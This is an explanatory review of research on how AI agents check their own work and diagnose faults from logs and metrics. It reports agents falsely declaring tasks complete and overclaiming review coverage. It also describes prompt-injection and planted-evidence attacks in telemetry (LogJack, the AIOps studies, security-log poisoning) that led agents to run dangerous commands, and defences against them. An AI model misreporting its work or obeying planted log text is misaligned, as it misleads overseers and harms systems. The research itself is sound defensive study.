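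Looking more often is not associated with more success either. On web tasks, GPT-6-Astra viewed a median of 7.5 images when it succeeded and 19 when it failed, probably because it kept looking when it was stuck. What an agent tests seems to matter more than how often it looks. Some agents also fail to act on a fault that is plainly visible on the screen.

Checking the screen can also miss a fault that doesn't appear there. In Core Ball, a game in which pins attach to a moving core, an agent corrected the angle of attachment and replayed the game through four attachments and a restart. The replay worked and the program built without errors, but the code failed the hidden tests because the game still recorded a pin's position as occupied after rejecting the pin for a collision. The web shop's order page may likewise not show a second payment request.

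An agent also checks its work against its own understanding of the requirement. In one mobile task, GPT-6-Astra had to copy a work schedule from a drawing of a wall chart. It recovered the start times and durations, but got one delay and the ends of two links between jobs wrong. It then based its tests on the same misreading, so they couldn't catch the errors.

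## Do agents recognise failures they can see?

An agent can check its work and still submit a faulty result. Sometimes the check doesn't trigger the fault, as when an agent tests a shop's checkout by pressing "Pay" once and the fault appears only on a second press. Other times the fault is visible in a test result or screenshot, but the agent overlooks it, can't fix it, or declares the task finished anyway. Observation tools can reveal hidden faults. They help less when the agent already has the evidence, so their value depends partly on how well agents act on what they see.

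### Grading the first complete solution

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents judge their own work correctly when they check it. It tested ten models on 89 tasks in a command-line terminal, with three attempts at each. The final grade can't show whether a check was correct, because an agent may change its work afterwards.

Three language models therefore read the record of each attempt and marked the command that produced the first complete solution, meaning one that attempted the whole task, even if it was wrong. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. About 98% of the replays gave a valid grade. Without access to the grade, the three models also recorded whether the agent's first round of checks had revealed an error.

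In one task, an agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The grader marked the agent's first complete version wrong. The agent then ran Coq's compiler, which rejected line 13. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction and rewrote the step, and the proof compiled. Luo and colleagues record this as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

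The agents ran some kind of check on 99.53% of their first complete solutions, although the harness's instructions didn't tell them to. Confirming that a file existed counted as a check, so the figure shows that agents rarely skip checking altogether but gives little information about how thorough their checks are. The three models that did the marking were 77% to 87% accurate on 20 attempts that the researchers had reviewed by hand.

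### Where errors escape

On average, 31.93% of the first complete solutions were correct. The agents' checks revealed an error in 61.43% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors revealed. For 100 first solutions, the averages give roughly these numbers:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check reveals an error | 3 | 42 |
| Check reveals no error | 29 | 26 |
| Total | 32 | 68 |

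The agents repair about 21 of the 42 wrong solutions that their checks expose. The rest stay wrong, as do the 26 wrong solutions that pass the checks.

When a check reports an error, it is right 92.65% of the time. A pass is much weaker evidence. About 29 of the 55 solutions that pass are correct, and the study's average of the per-model rates is 51.52%. A correct solution passes about 90% of the time and a wrong one about 39% of the time, so a pass raises the chance that the work is correct from 32% to just over half.

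The agents probably missed many of the 26 errors because they chose the wrong check, not because they had too little to observe. They could already run commands, start programs and read files in the environment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". It had pushed the code to a different branch from the one the pull request used, so the requested change never arrived. Running the tests again couldn't have revealed this, but opening the pull request would have. In 56 of the study's inaccurate claims, the agent treated a completed step or a narrow check as proof that the whole thing worked.

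The 21 exposed but unrepaired errors are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues counted an error as detected if the check's output revealed it, even if the agent didn't notice at first. The 21 therefore include both errors that agents overlooked and errors they recognised but couldn't fix, and Luo and colleagues didn't separate the two.

### What checking gained

Despite these losses, the agents solved many more tasks by continuing to work after their first complete solution than they would have by submitting it. Average accuracy rose from 31.93% to 57.34%, and every model gained at least 14.6 percentage points.

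Some of this gain may not come from checking. The first complete solution could be a rough draft that the agent never meant to submit, and an agent with no chance to check might have written its first solution more carefully. No group of agents worked without checks, so the 25.4 points measure the effect of everything the agents did after the first complete version.

The 100-solution example ends with about 53 correct solutions, a few short of the actual average, because it includes only the first round of checks. Agents sometimes fixed an error later that this round had missed. The difference is larger for strong models, as these results (in percent) show:

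| Model | Correct at first | Errors revealed | Revealed errors repaired | Correct at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

GPT-5.5's initial successes and its repairs of errors found in the first round add up to about 68%. Its final score was almost 79%, so it must have later repaired at least another ten solutions per hundred whose faults the first round did not expose. For the small Qwen model, initial successes and repairs of errors found in the first round account for the whole final score.

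The stronger models found a smaller share of their errors on the first check, perhaps because they had already avoided the obvious ones. But they were much better at repairing the errors they found. Across the ten models, repair rates and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that showing a weak agent more of its errors will achieve little if it can't fix them. It doesn't prove that better repair would raise a given model's accuracy by a similar amount, since more capable models tend to do everything better.

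### Declaring success anyway

It is easier to tell whether an agent had evidence of its failure in robot tasks, because the last photographs it received often show the outcome. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two agents control simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as setting a table or arranging dominoes. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6-Astra. Each agent decided when to stop, without ever seeing the scoring software's result.

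Most of the agents' claims of completion were true. But when they failed, Claude Code still declared the task complete 82.1% of the time, and Codex 70.9% of the time. A fresh copy of GPT-6-Astra then judged the final camera images, using the task instruction and a hint that the agents had also received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed more than 95% of the true completions, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

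Codex and the judge used the same model, so an inability to interpret the images can't explain Codex's failures. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without taking another look, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims that way. But the harness had already sent them new images after every movement, and the judge used only those images. An agent may pay less attention to the final image after a long series of actions, while a judge has only one question to answer, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Bai and colleagues limited the comparison to 23 tasks, mostly leaving out those in which the judge struggled to recognise success from a final image, so the judge's figures don't apply to outcomes that an image can't show.

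In the domino task, a swinging pendulum had to topple a row of dominoes onto a bell. Codex told the user that it had placed four upright dominoes and that one had fallen over, then marked the task as done. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain. Codex had seen the fallen domino but hadn't concluded that the task had failed.

The way an agent has to report its result may also affect whether it admits failure. In *RUIBench*, an agent could end a task by calling either "done" or "give up". In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, the agent had to file a report and state separately whether it had succeeded. GPT-6-Astra correctly reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts and falsely claimed success in 3. Two systems using Claude Opus correctly reported 14 of 38 failures and 12 of 41. The tasks and tools differed between the two benchmarks, so the contrast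 with Codex's 70.9% is only suggestive. But a separate question about success is easy to add, and it gives an agent that has seen a fallen domino a natural place to report the failure.

Agents also give misleading accounts of work that involves no difficult images. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and report how much they had covered. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. In 67.9% of runs the agent missed at least one file entirely, and in 80.4% of those runs its report claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap.

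The agent's own record showed which files it had opened, so it needed no new tool to discover the omission. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that had at least touched every file. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates are likely to be higher than in ordinary work. The rates also don't distinguish an agent that lost track of its work from one that knowingly presented unfinished work as finished, a possibility that matters when agents can game their checks.

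### When more feedback changes nothing

A harness can also report failures to the agent. *RUIBench* added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed each object correctly. When the agent received these results, the share of failures it declared complete fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Each condition had 60 episodes and 16 failures, so the difference is a single episode. Success remained at 73.3%. Letting the robot retry failed actions automatically didn't help either, as only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp. A task can also fail when every individual action succeeds, for example if the robot places a domino firmly in the wrong spot.

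Han (2026) found a similar problem on live websites in *WebFovea*. When an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 clicked on something and the page stayed the same, the harness added a note saying there had been "no detectable change". Han tried this on ten tasks in which the agent had been repeating itself. The agent acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but kept repeating the action. It solved none of the tasks and used the same 400 steps as before.

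A note like this shows an agent that something is wrong but not what to do about it. In this project the cause was often the harness. The model received a shrunken copy of each screenshot, but the harness treated its coordinates as positions on the full-size page, so the model's accurately aimed clicks landed at three quarters of the intended distance across and down. A version whose main change was to fix this error solved 20 of 24 test tasks, up from 8, though it included other changes.

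Some of the feedback was also false. The harness initially checked only the main page for changes, so when a click worked inside an embedded chart, it reported that nothing had happened. The model then abandoned an action that had succeeded. Another tool let the agent read a page's underlying text to verify a value. Han tested it on six tasks, and it fixed none of them. The agent used it in five, but often searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 places on the page.

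The agent's score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 over four submissions to a competition, using the same model. Han attributes the improvement to the harness, while acknowledging some variation between runs on changing websites. Part of the gain came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. The negative results rest on very few tasks, but they suggest that an agent won't always make good use of additional signals.

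### Asking another model to judge

The fresh judge in *RUIBench* did well with only the task and pictures of the outcome. Judges that read an agent's transcript have done much worse. Advani found that false successes made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail customer service, and asked five models to identify them. Each model's score is the chance that it finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No model scored above 0.65 with any prompt, including those that listed what to verify. Showing the model the full task specification didn't help either.

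Advani found that the judges consistently rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. Removing the agent's final message improved the best judge's score from 0.58 to 0.64. But removing all of the agent's own words didn't solve the problem, so the judges also had trouble interpreting the record of what the tools had done.

Advani tested this further with AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, shopping, music and payment apps. The agent wrote either "success" or "fail" to a database when it finished, and the judges saw a bare list of its actions. The agents marked 75.8% of their failures as successes. In a typical false success, the agent read information from an app many times but changed nothing, even though the task required a change. The judges' best score was 0.54, and they tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign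 of progress. The 75.8% figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and covers only two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents report false successes.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably make the customer-service agents more honest. The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. It often reasoned about why an action should have worked, then used that reasoning as evidence that the action had worked.

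A simple classifier that learned word patterns from labelled runs scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks it hadn't seen. Advani reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about 22% of them. The classifier is still clearly ahead on the other scores. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

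These judges used older models than the one in *RUIBench* and worked on different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the evidence. Still, a database query would show directly whether a refund exists, while the customer-service judges had to infer it from a conversation.

### An evaluator that operates the application

In March 2026, Anthropic described an experiment with an evaluator agent that could gather its own evidence. A planner agent expanded a one-sentence request into a detailed specification, and a builder agent wrote the software. The evaluator then clicked through the running software in a browser and tested the server and database. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean. One stage of a project to build a video game maker had 27 criteria. If the work fell below any of the evaluator's thresholds, the builder received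 a list of faults to fix.

The experiment used a separate evaluator because Claude tended to praise its own work, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. At first, the evaluator was lenient too, and would find real problems and then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal". It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and changing its instructions before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in parts of the application it hadn't explored thoroughly. Still, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder criticise its own work.

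For the game maker, the engineer compared this system with a single agent, both running Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked about right at first, but its layout wasted space and the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, though one level had a wall too high to jump over.

The better result can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. The full system also had the planner, which produced a specification with 16 features. The system divided the work into ten stages with agreed criteria and used far more computing time. The published comparison covers one request and one run of each system, judged by the engineer who built them. A fairer test would remove only the evaluator and preferably give the builder the same budget to test its own work.

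After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the division into stages and had the evaluator inspect the work at the end. The evaluator was now unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could handle alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music-production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture any sound. An evaluator's value therefore depends on both the task and the model, so developers may need to test whether it is still worthwhile after the next release.

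### Training agents to check and repair

Another remedy is to train the model to make better use of its checks. Luo and colleagues had a smaller "student" model work on a task until it produced a complete solution. A stronger "teacher", GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution against the original requirements, repair any fault and check again. It was not to derive the expected answer from the program under test. If a check failed, it was to consider whether the check itself might be faulty before changing the work.

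The researchers kept only the runs in which the final result passed the official grader. They removed the special instructions and trained the student to imitate the teacher's part of the run, with its own earlier work as context. This taught the student how to handle the kinds of mistakes that it actually makes. For comparison, they trained other copies on runs that the teacher had completed from start to finish. Each student had about 7,500 training examples, covering the same tasks under both methods. The success rates on the terminal benchmark, in percent, were:

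| Student model | Before training | Trained on full teacher runs | Trained on checking and repair | Gain from checking and repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59 | 27.72 | 36.33 | 9.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44 | 55.06 | 63.30 | 16.85 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20 | 45.32 | 49.81 | 11.61 |

Training on full teacher runs also lowered the students' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a separate software-repair benchmark, by 6 to 26 points. Training on checking and repair changed them by −2.2 to +4.3 points, which makes it less likely that students trained this way had merely learned habits that suited the terminal tasks.

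The gains came from more than better checking. On average, the students' first complete solutions became 5.5 points more accurate, and the improvement they made afterwards grew by 7.2 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify work may also influence an agent's earlier decisions. Their breakdown doesn't distinguish between finding more errors and repairing more of those found.

The method needs a teacher that is better than the student and a reliable grader to select the training examples. Both are harder to find for the most capable models and for tasks without a clear answer. After training, all three students still scored well below the teacher's 78.65%.

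Another approach is to train agents to admit failure, but this may not carry over from one kind of task to another. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave an earlier model, o3, impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Those reviews were possible to complete, so an agent that had learned to recognise impossible tasks would still have needed to notice that it had stopped before reading everything.

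## Are production logs and metrics useful, and can they be trusted?

Some faults never occur on a test copy, so an agent can check the copy thoroughly and still miss them. A database may run out of connections only when thousands of customers arrive at once, or a live setting may differ from the one on the copy. In the web shop, the faulty load balancer may exist only in the live system. An agent can look for such faults in production logs and metrics, but these records can include text written by customers and strangers.

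### What each kind of record shows

Logs describe single events, such as a failed payment. Metrics track counts and timings, and traces show which component called which.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in an online shop where these records complemented one another. A bad setting left the inventory service's address pointing to no running program, so the shopping cart's requests to it failed. The inventory service raised no errors, but its metrics showed traffic falling from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. The cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and its logs recorded refused connections to the inventory service. The chain of calls linked the errors customers saw to the cart, and the cart to the inventory service.

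Two specialised diagnosis agents blamed the cart, as an agent that looked only for errors would. One followed a fixed procedure that didn't include reading the logs. The other examined only the calls each service received, so it couldn't notice a service that had stopped receiving any.

### How well agents find faults

Bi and colleagues combined eight public datasets into a test of 90 incidents, each with telemetry from before and during the fault. A method had to name the component that caused the incident, and it succeeded if its first answer was right. These are the success rates in percent, with the language-model results averaged over two or three mid-tier models:

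| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Codex, with the model writing its own analysis code | 77.2 |
| An agent that writes its own database queries | 72.8 |
| A single model call with evidence selected by fixed rules | 65.3 |
| Five published diagnosis agents | 15.6–53.3 |
| Seven statistical and causal methods | 5.9–38.9 |
| Random guessing | 5.5 |

The published agents prescribe part of the investigation in advance, while the three better methods let the model reason freely about the evidence. The best single run, with GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, got 88.9% right. It cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes per incident.

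The test may overstate how useful telemetry is in practice. Bi and colleagues excluded 56 of the 542 incidents they screened because neither a judge model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data. They removed another 69 because something was already wrong before the fault, although live systems often have several problems at once. The faults also came from fault-injection tools, competition organisers and drills. The results show that agents can read telemetry well, but not how many faults an agent would find in production telemetry and miss on a test copy.

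Models score much lower when a test requires a complete explanation. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 incidents. The models named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified chain of causes in 61.5%. They found the exact set of causes in 20.7%.

Another benchmark tests whether agents can identify the components responsible for failures in systems that run on Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of running programs. When Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) appeared in May, every leading model scored below 50%. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%. The measure, average precision at full recall, rewards finding all the responsible components without including others. This is stricter than checking only whether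 the first answer is right, so the score doesn't contradict the 88.9%.

Agents often fail even when they can access the decisive evidence, as the robot-control agents did. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 records of agents investigating incidents. In the wrong diagnoses they analysed, agents had omitted evidence, misread it or reasoned without support. One agent reached the service that had caused the fault but didn't look at its metrics, then went back to the symptom and blamed the affected service. Lu and colleagues then built an add-on that makes an agent base its diagnosis on evidence and verify it. On two other benchmarks, the add-on raised the share of correct first answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent and model.

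Stronger models may not avoid such errors on their own. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study of five models in which the main kinds of error persisted in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone didn't remove them. Bi and colleagues found large gains from stronger models, but tested those models only in the harnesses that let them investigate freely. A rigid harness may prevent a strong model from using its ability.

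Finding a fault is also only part of checking a repair. Suppose duplicate payments in the web shop fall by half after the agent's repair goes live. The repair may have worked, or fewer customers may have lost their connections that afternoon. To tell which, the agent has to compare similar periods, or count the timeouts and see how many still led to a second charge. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change live systems and verify the results themselves.

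### Whether more data helps

The incidents in Bi and colleagues' test contained between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of telemetry, but an agent that can write programs doesn't have to read them all. In the inventory incident, Codex wrote code that compared every measurement before and during the fault. The cart's error rate ranked first, and the same output included the refused connections. Codex reached the right answer in seven commands.

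The three better methods did worse on incidents with more kinds of data. They were right 52% to 71% of the time on the 17 incidents that had metrics, traces, logs and Kubernetes event records, and 77% to 96% of the time on the ten with metrics alone. But these were different incidents, and the 17 came from only two of the datasets, so they may have been harder. To measure the effect of the data itself, someone would have to run the same agent on the same incident with and without the logs.

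Looking at more of the system doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis either. With Codex, the weaker GPT-6 Luna queried 16% of the components and GPT-6.1 Sol queried 12%, yet Sol's accuracy was 17.8 points higher. With more time to reason, both models queried more components, but their accuracy improved by only two to four points.

Selecting the evidence before the model sees it may help. *EviRCA* (2026) reports that letting a model explore raw telemetry freely is costly and unstable, and proposes that fixed rules extract the evidence and the model only reason about it. Its example of free exploration is RCA-Agent, in which one model plans and another writes the code. Bi and colleagues also found this design weak, scoring 43.3%, and noted that its planner never sees the data. They left *EviRCA* out of their comparison because it needs custom code for each system. Their closest equivalent, the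 single call with evidence chosen by rules, trailed Codex by about 12 points on average but by only 4.5 with the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, warn that an agent with unlimited access to a cloud account's history will keep retrieving records until its context is full, and that nearly all of them will be harmless. They argue this but didn't test it against an alternative. It's plausible for an agent that reads records directly, but less so for one that can filter and count them with code. So how an agent searches telemetry probably matters more than how much is available.

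### Who writes the logs

When a request fails, developers want to know what caused it, so software often logs the request's contents. If somebody tries to log in as a user who doesn't exist, the log may include the name they typed. A web server may record the address of a missing page and the visitor's browser description, and the visitor can choose both. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that cloud providers also record file names and browser descriptions exactly as they receive them.

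A stranger can therefore write to the logs without breaking into anything. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls telemetry "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". An agent reading a web page faces a similar danger, but people seldom expect to find a stranger's text in their own company's logs.

### Planted commands: LogJack

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests what agents do when logs contain commands from an attacker. Its benchmark places 42 payloads in realistic Amazon cloud logs, error reports and build output. Of these, 32 are attacks and ten are harmless controls. The attacks try to grant extra permissions, copy data, change settings or run the attacker's code. Some use obvious override phrases, while others imitate a company's repair instructions or split a command across several lines.

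Each agent had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The harness intercepted every command so that none took effect, and it ended the conversation when a command matched a list of dangerous patterns. Shah tested each of eight models under three instructions. The first allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, the second told it to report its findings without carrying out any fixes, and the third told it to carry out any fix it found. Each model had 160 trials under each instruction, with five attempts at each attack.

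The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a model ran a dangerous command. A planted command counts only if the model's first dangerous command matched it exactly.

| Model | Planted command, allowed to fix | Any dangerous command, allowed to fix | Any dangerous command in harmless cases, allowed to fix | Planted command, told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 | 30.0 |
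| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

Telling the model only to report reduced the planted-command rate to below 2% for every model except Llama. In the six attacks that ran the attacker's code, telling the model to carry out fixes, rather than merely allowing it to, raised the number of attempts in which GPT-4o ran the code from 22 to 28 out of 30, but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19. The two Claude models never ran it under any instruction.

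Disguising the attack made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five attempts, but all five times it obeyed another that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral wrote that the logs documented the solution, then ran the attacker's command. The attack works because it would be reasonable to treat a genuine repair manual this way.

Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 80% of attempts, yet it ran a dangerous command in 15.6%. In one case Gemini noticed a suspicious outside address in the planted command, removed it and ran the rest, which would have changed a live setting.

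Shah also tried filters that cloud companies sell to catch prompt injection. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none. Amazon's didn't inspect what tools return to the model, so it couldn't detect the attacks. An open-source filter detected one but flagged a harmless log. The filters recognised the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log formatting, so timestamps and error messages were enough to hide them. Checking the agent's proposed commands worked somewhat better, because a dangerous command is easier to recognise than a misleading log entry.

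### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often in harmless attempts (9 of 50, or 18%) as in attempts under attack (25 of 160, or 15.6%). In 14 of those 25, it ran the planted command. The attacks therefore seem to have influenced which dangerous command Opus ran more than how often it ran one.

Shah included some harmless logs of incidents that people had already resolved, with the commands they had used, to see whether a model would run those commands again. In the web shop, an agent that made this mistake might read about yesterday's refund and issue it again. Defences against attackers would not prevent this, because no attacker wrote the log entry.

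The 18% is a rough estimate based on nine failures in 50 attempts, five on each of ten logs. As few as two logs could account for all nine failures. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 31%. The list of dangerous patterns was also unvalidated and may have matched some commands that an engineer would consider acceptable.

Sonnet 4.6 shows the reverse pattern. It never ran a planted command and ran nothing dangerous in the harmless cases, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 of the 160 attempts under attack. The attacks may have pushed it towards drastic repairs, but the attack logs also described different errors from the harmless logs, and those errors may have called for stronger action. Either way, its score of zero for planted commands makes it look safer than it was.

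When Shah told the models only to report, none ran a dangerous command in any harmless case. The instruction therefore helped against overeagerness as well as attacks, but Llama didn't follow it in nearly a third of attacks. Removing the tools that run commands would prevent such actions even when a model doesn't follow the instruction.

*LogJack* has a single author, Shah, who ran the tests on two days in April 2026. The leading companies have since released newer models. The agents in the tests could attempt almost any command, while agents in real use may have tighter limits, and Shah tested no commercial debugging agent. Shah also placed the text directly in the data that the agents read, so the rates don't account for how hard it would be to get the text there.

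### Planted evidence

An attacker can mislead an agent with false evidence about a system's state, such as data that makes a healthy server seem to have an outdated part. This differs from a false instruction, which tells the agent what to do, such as granting a stranger access. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction by listing telemetry tampering under data poisoning, separately from prompt injection.

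False evidence in a log is harder for an agent to resist than instructions planted there. An agent can refuse every instruction it finds in a log and still do its job, but it has to believe some of the log to diagnose anything. False evidence can also cause harm when the agent has no power to act, because a person may act on its mistaken report.

Forged evidence can also corrupt an agent's checks of its own work. In the earlier example of 100 repairs, 57 of the 60 working repairs and 8 of the 40 broken ones passed a test, so a repair that passed had an 88% chance of working. Suppose an attacker who benefits from a fault can forge evidence that lets half of the other 32 broken repairs pass. Now 24 broken repairs pass, and the chance falls to 70%, even though the agent ran the same check and drew a sensible conclusion from what it saw.

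Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, showed that outsiders can steer operations agents in this way. Their attacker had no inside access and no knowledge of the agent. An automated tool explored a website's public pages and sent faulty requests with the attacker's text in every field it could alter. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the resulting errors and recommended a harmful repair. On a social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 telemetry entries.

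Pasquini and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, five times each. The repairs were installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. In 90% of the 180 attempts, the agent proposed or carried out the repair the attacker wanted.

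By contrast, ordinary prompt injections that told the agent to ignore its instructions never succeeded. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten of them, three times each, on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and attached the same kind of harmful repair. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half the attempts and mostly ignored it in the rest. The texts that had succeeded earlier also recommended an action, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of false evidence, but it suggests that a false explanation makes a harmful recommendation far more persuasive.

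The attacker's requests also produced real errors, which set off an alert and made the false explanation more believable. If the agent compared the logs with the metrics, it would find that errors had increased, but agreement between two records is weak confirmation when the same person can influence both.

Some agents made the attacker's false explanation more convincing. One looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the explanation. A person reviewing the proposal would then see accurate details that an outsider shouldn't know, and might trust the proposal more.

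The 90% rate was measured in conditions that favoured the attacker. The applications had no real faults, so there was no true cause for the agent to find instead of the false one. The models tested are now old, and GPT-4.1 already resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o. Another model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's goal, though the researchers checked 20 of its judgements and found no mistakes. But an attacker can try repeatedly, so even a much lower success rate per attempt could be dangerous.

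### Misleading a security analyst

Companies also use language models to read security logs and decide which events deserve attention. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on this work. The logs recorded break-in attempts, each of which included text meant to hide it. The model had to label the event, summarise it or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four types of planted text and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious log entries.

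Direct orders to call the event harmless never changed the label. When there was no defence, text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator made the model label 68% of attacks harmless. For summaries, the most effective text imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict, and it misled the model in 96% of cases. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They almost never used a label such as "harmless", so a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed the problem.

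Planted text that only imitated encoded data had no effect on any task. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini could recognise the attacks well enough, and that the successful texts caused its mistakes.

The defences helped unevenly. Marking log fields as untrusted data reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 13.2%, and restricting the model to fixed answers instead of filtering lowered it to 11.8%. But the false administrator attack succeeded more often with fixed answers (33%) than with marked fields alone (15%), because the model still read the false claim before choosing an answer. The study used one old model, artificial logs and no tools, so we can't use it to predict how often a current agent would fail. An agent that could query other records might discover the deception or encounter more planted text.

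### Removing outsiders' text

Telemetry is in one way easier to defend than web pages, because developers know in advance which parts of most log entries come from their own software and which come from users. Pasquini and colleagues used this to build a sanitiser. Before the agent starts work, the sanitiser sends a harmless marker through every input it can find, searches the telemetry for the marker, and builds a template for each entry that contains it. When the agent requests the logs, the sanitiser replaces each user-written part with a neutral label, such as "User 12".

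The sanitiser always gives the same text the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Human engineers can still open the original. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the sanitiser in place, none succeeded.

To test whether sanitising the telemetry made the agent less useful, they ran 12 tasks three times each from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in simulated online services. The agent, running GPT-4.1, succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts with the original telemetry and 17 with the sanitised version. This is encouraging but weak evidence. With both versions, the agent failed all nine attempts to diagnose the type of fault, so those tasks couldn't reveal any loss. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and neither depends on what a visitor typed.

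Some faults depend on the text that the sanitiser hides. If the shop's checkout fails whenever a delivery note contains an emoji, the sanitiser could hide the character that explains the failure. The agent might then need a description of the text, such as its length and the types of character in it. The sanitiser also protects only the fields it knows about, so a new page or a missed input could let an attacker's words through. Pasquini and colleagues repeated the original attacks but didn't test an attacker who was looking for such gaps.

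Removing text also doesn't stop an attacker from sending thousands of failing requests, which the metrics will count correctly. The agent may then conclude that a good repair has failed and undo it. Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating what the provider records itself, such as the identity behind a request, from what the visitor supplies. Their prototype groups events using only the provider's fields, which can reveal that one account produced most of the errors. It doesn't yet shield the model from visitors' text.

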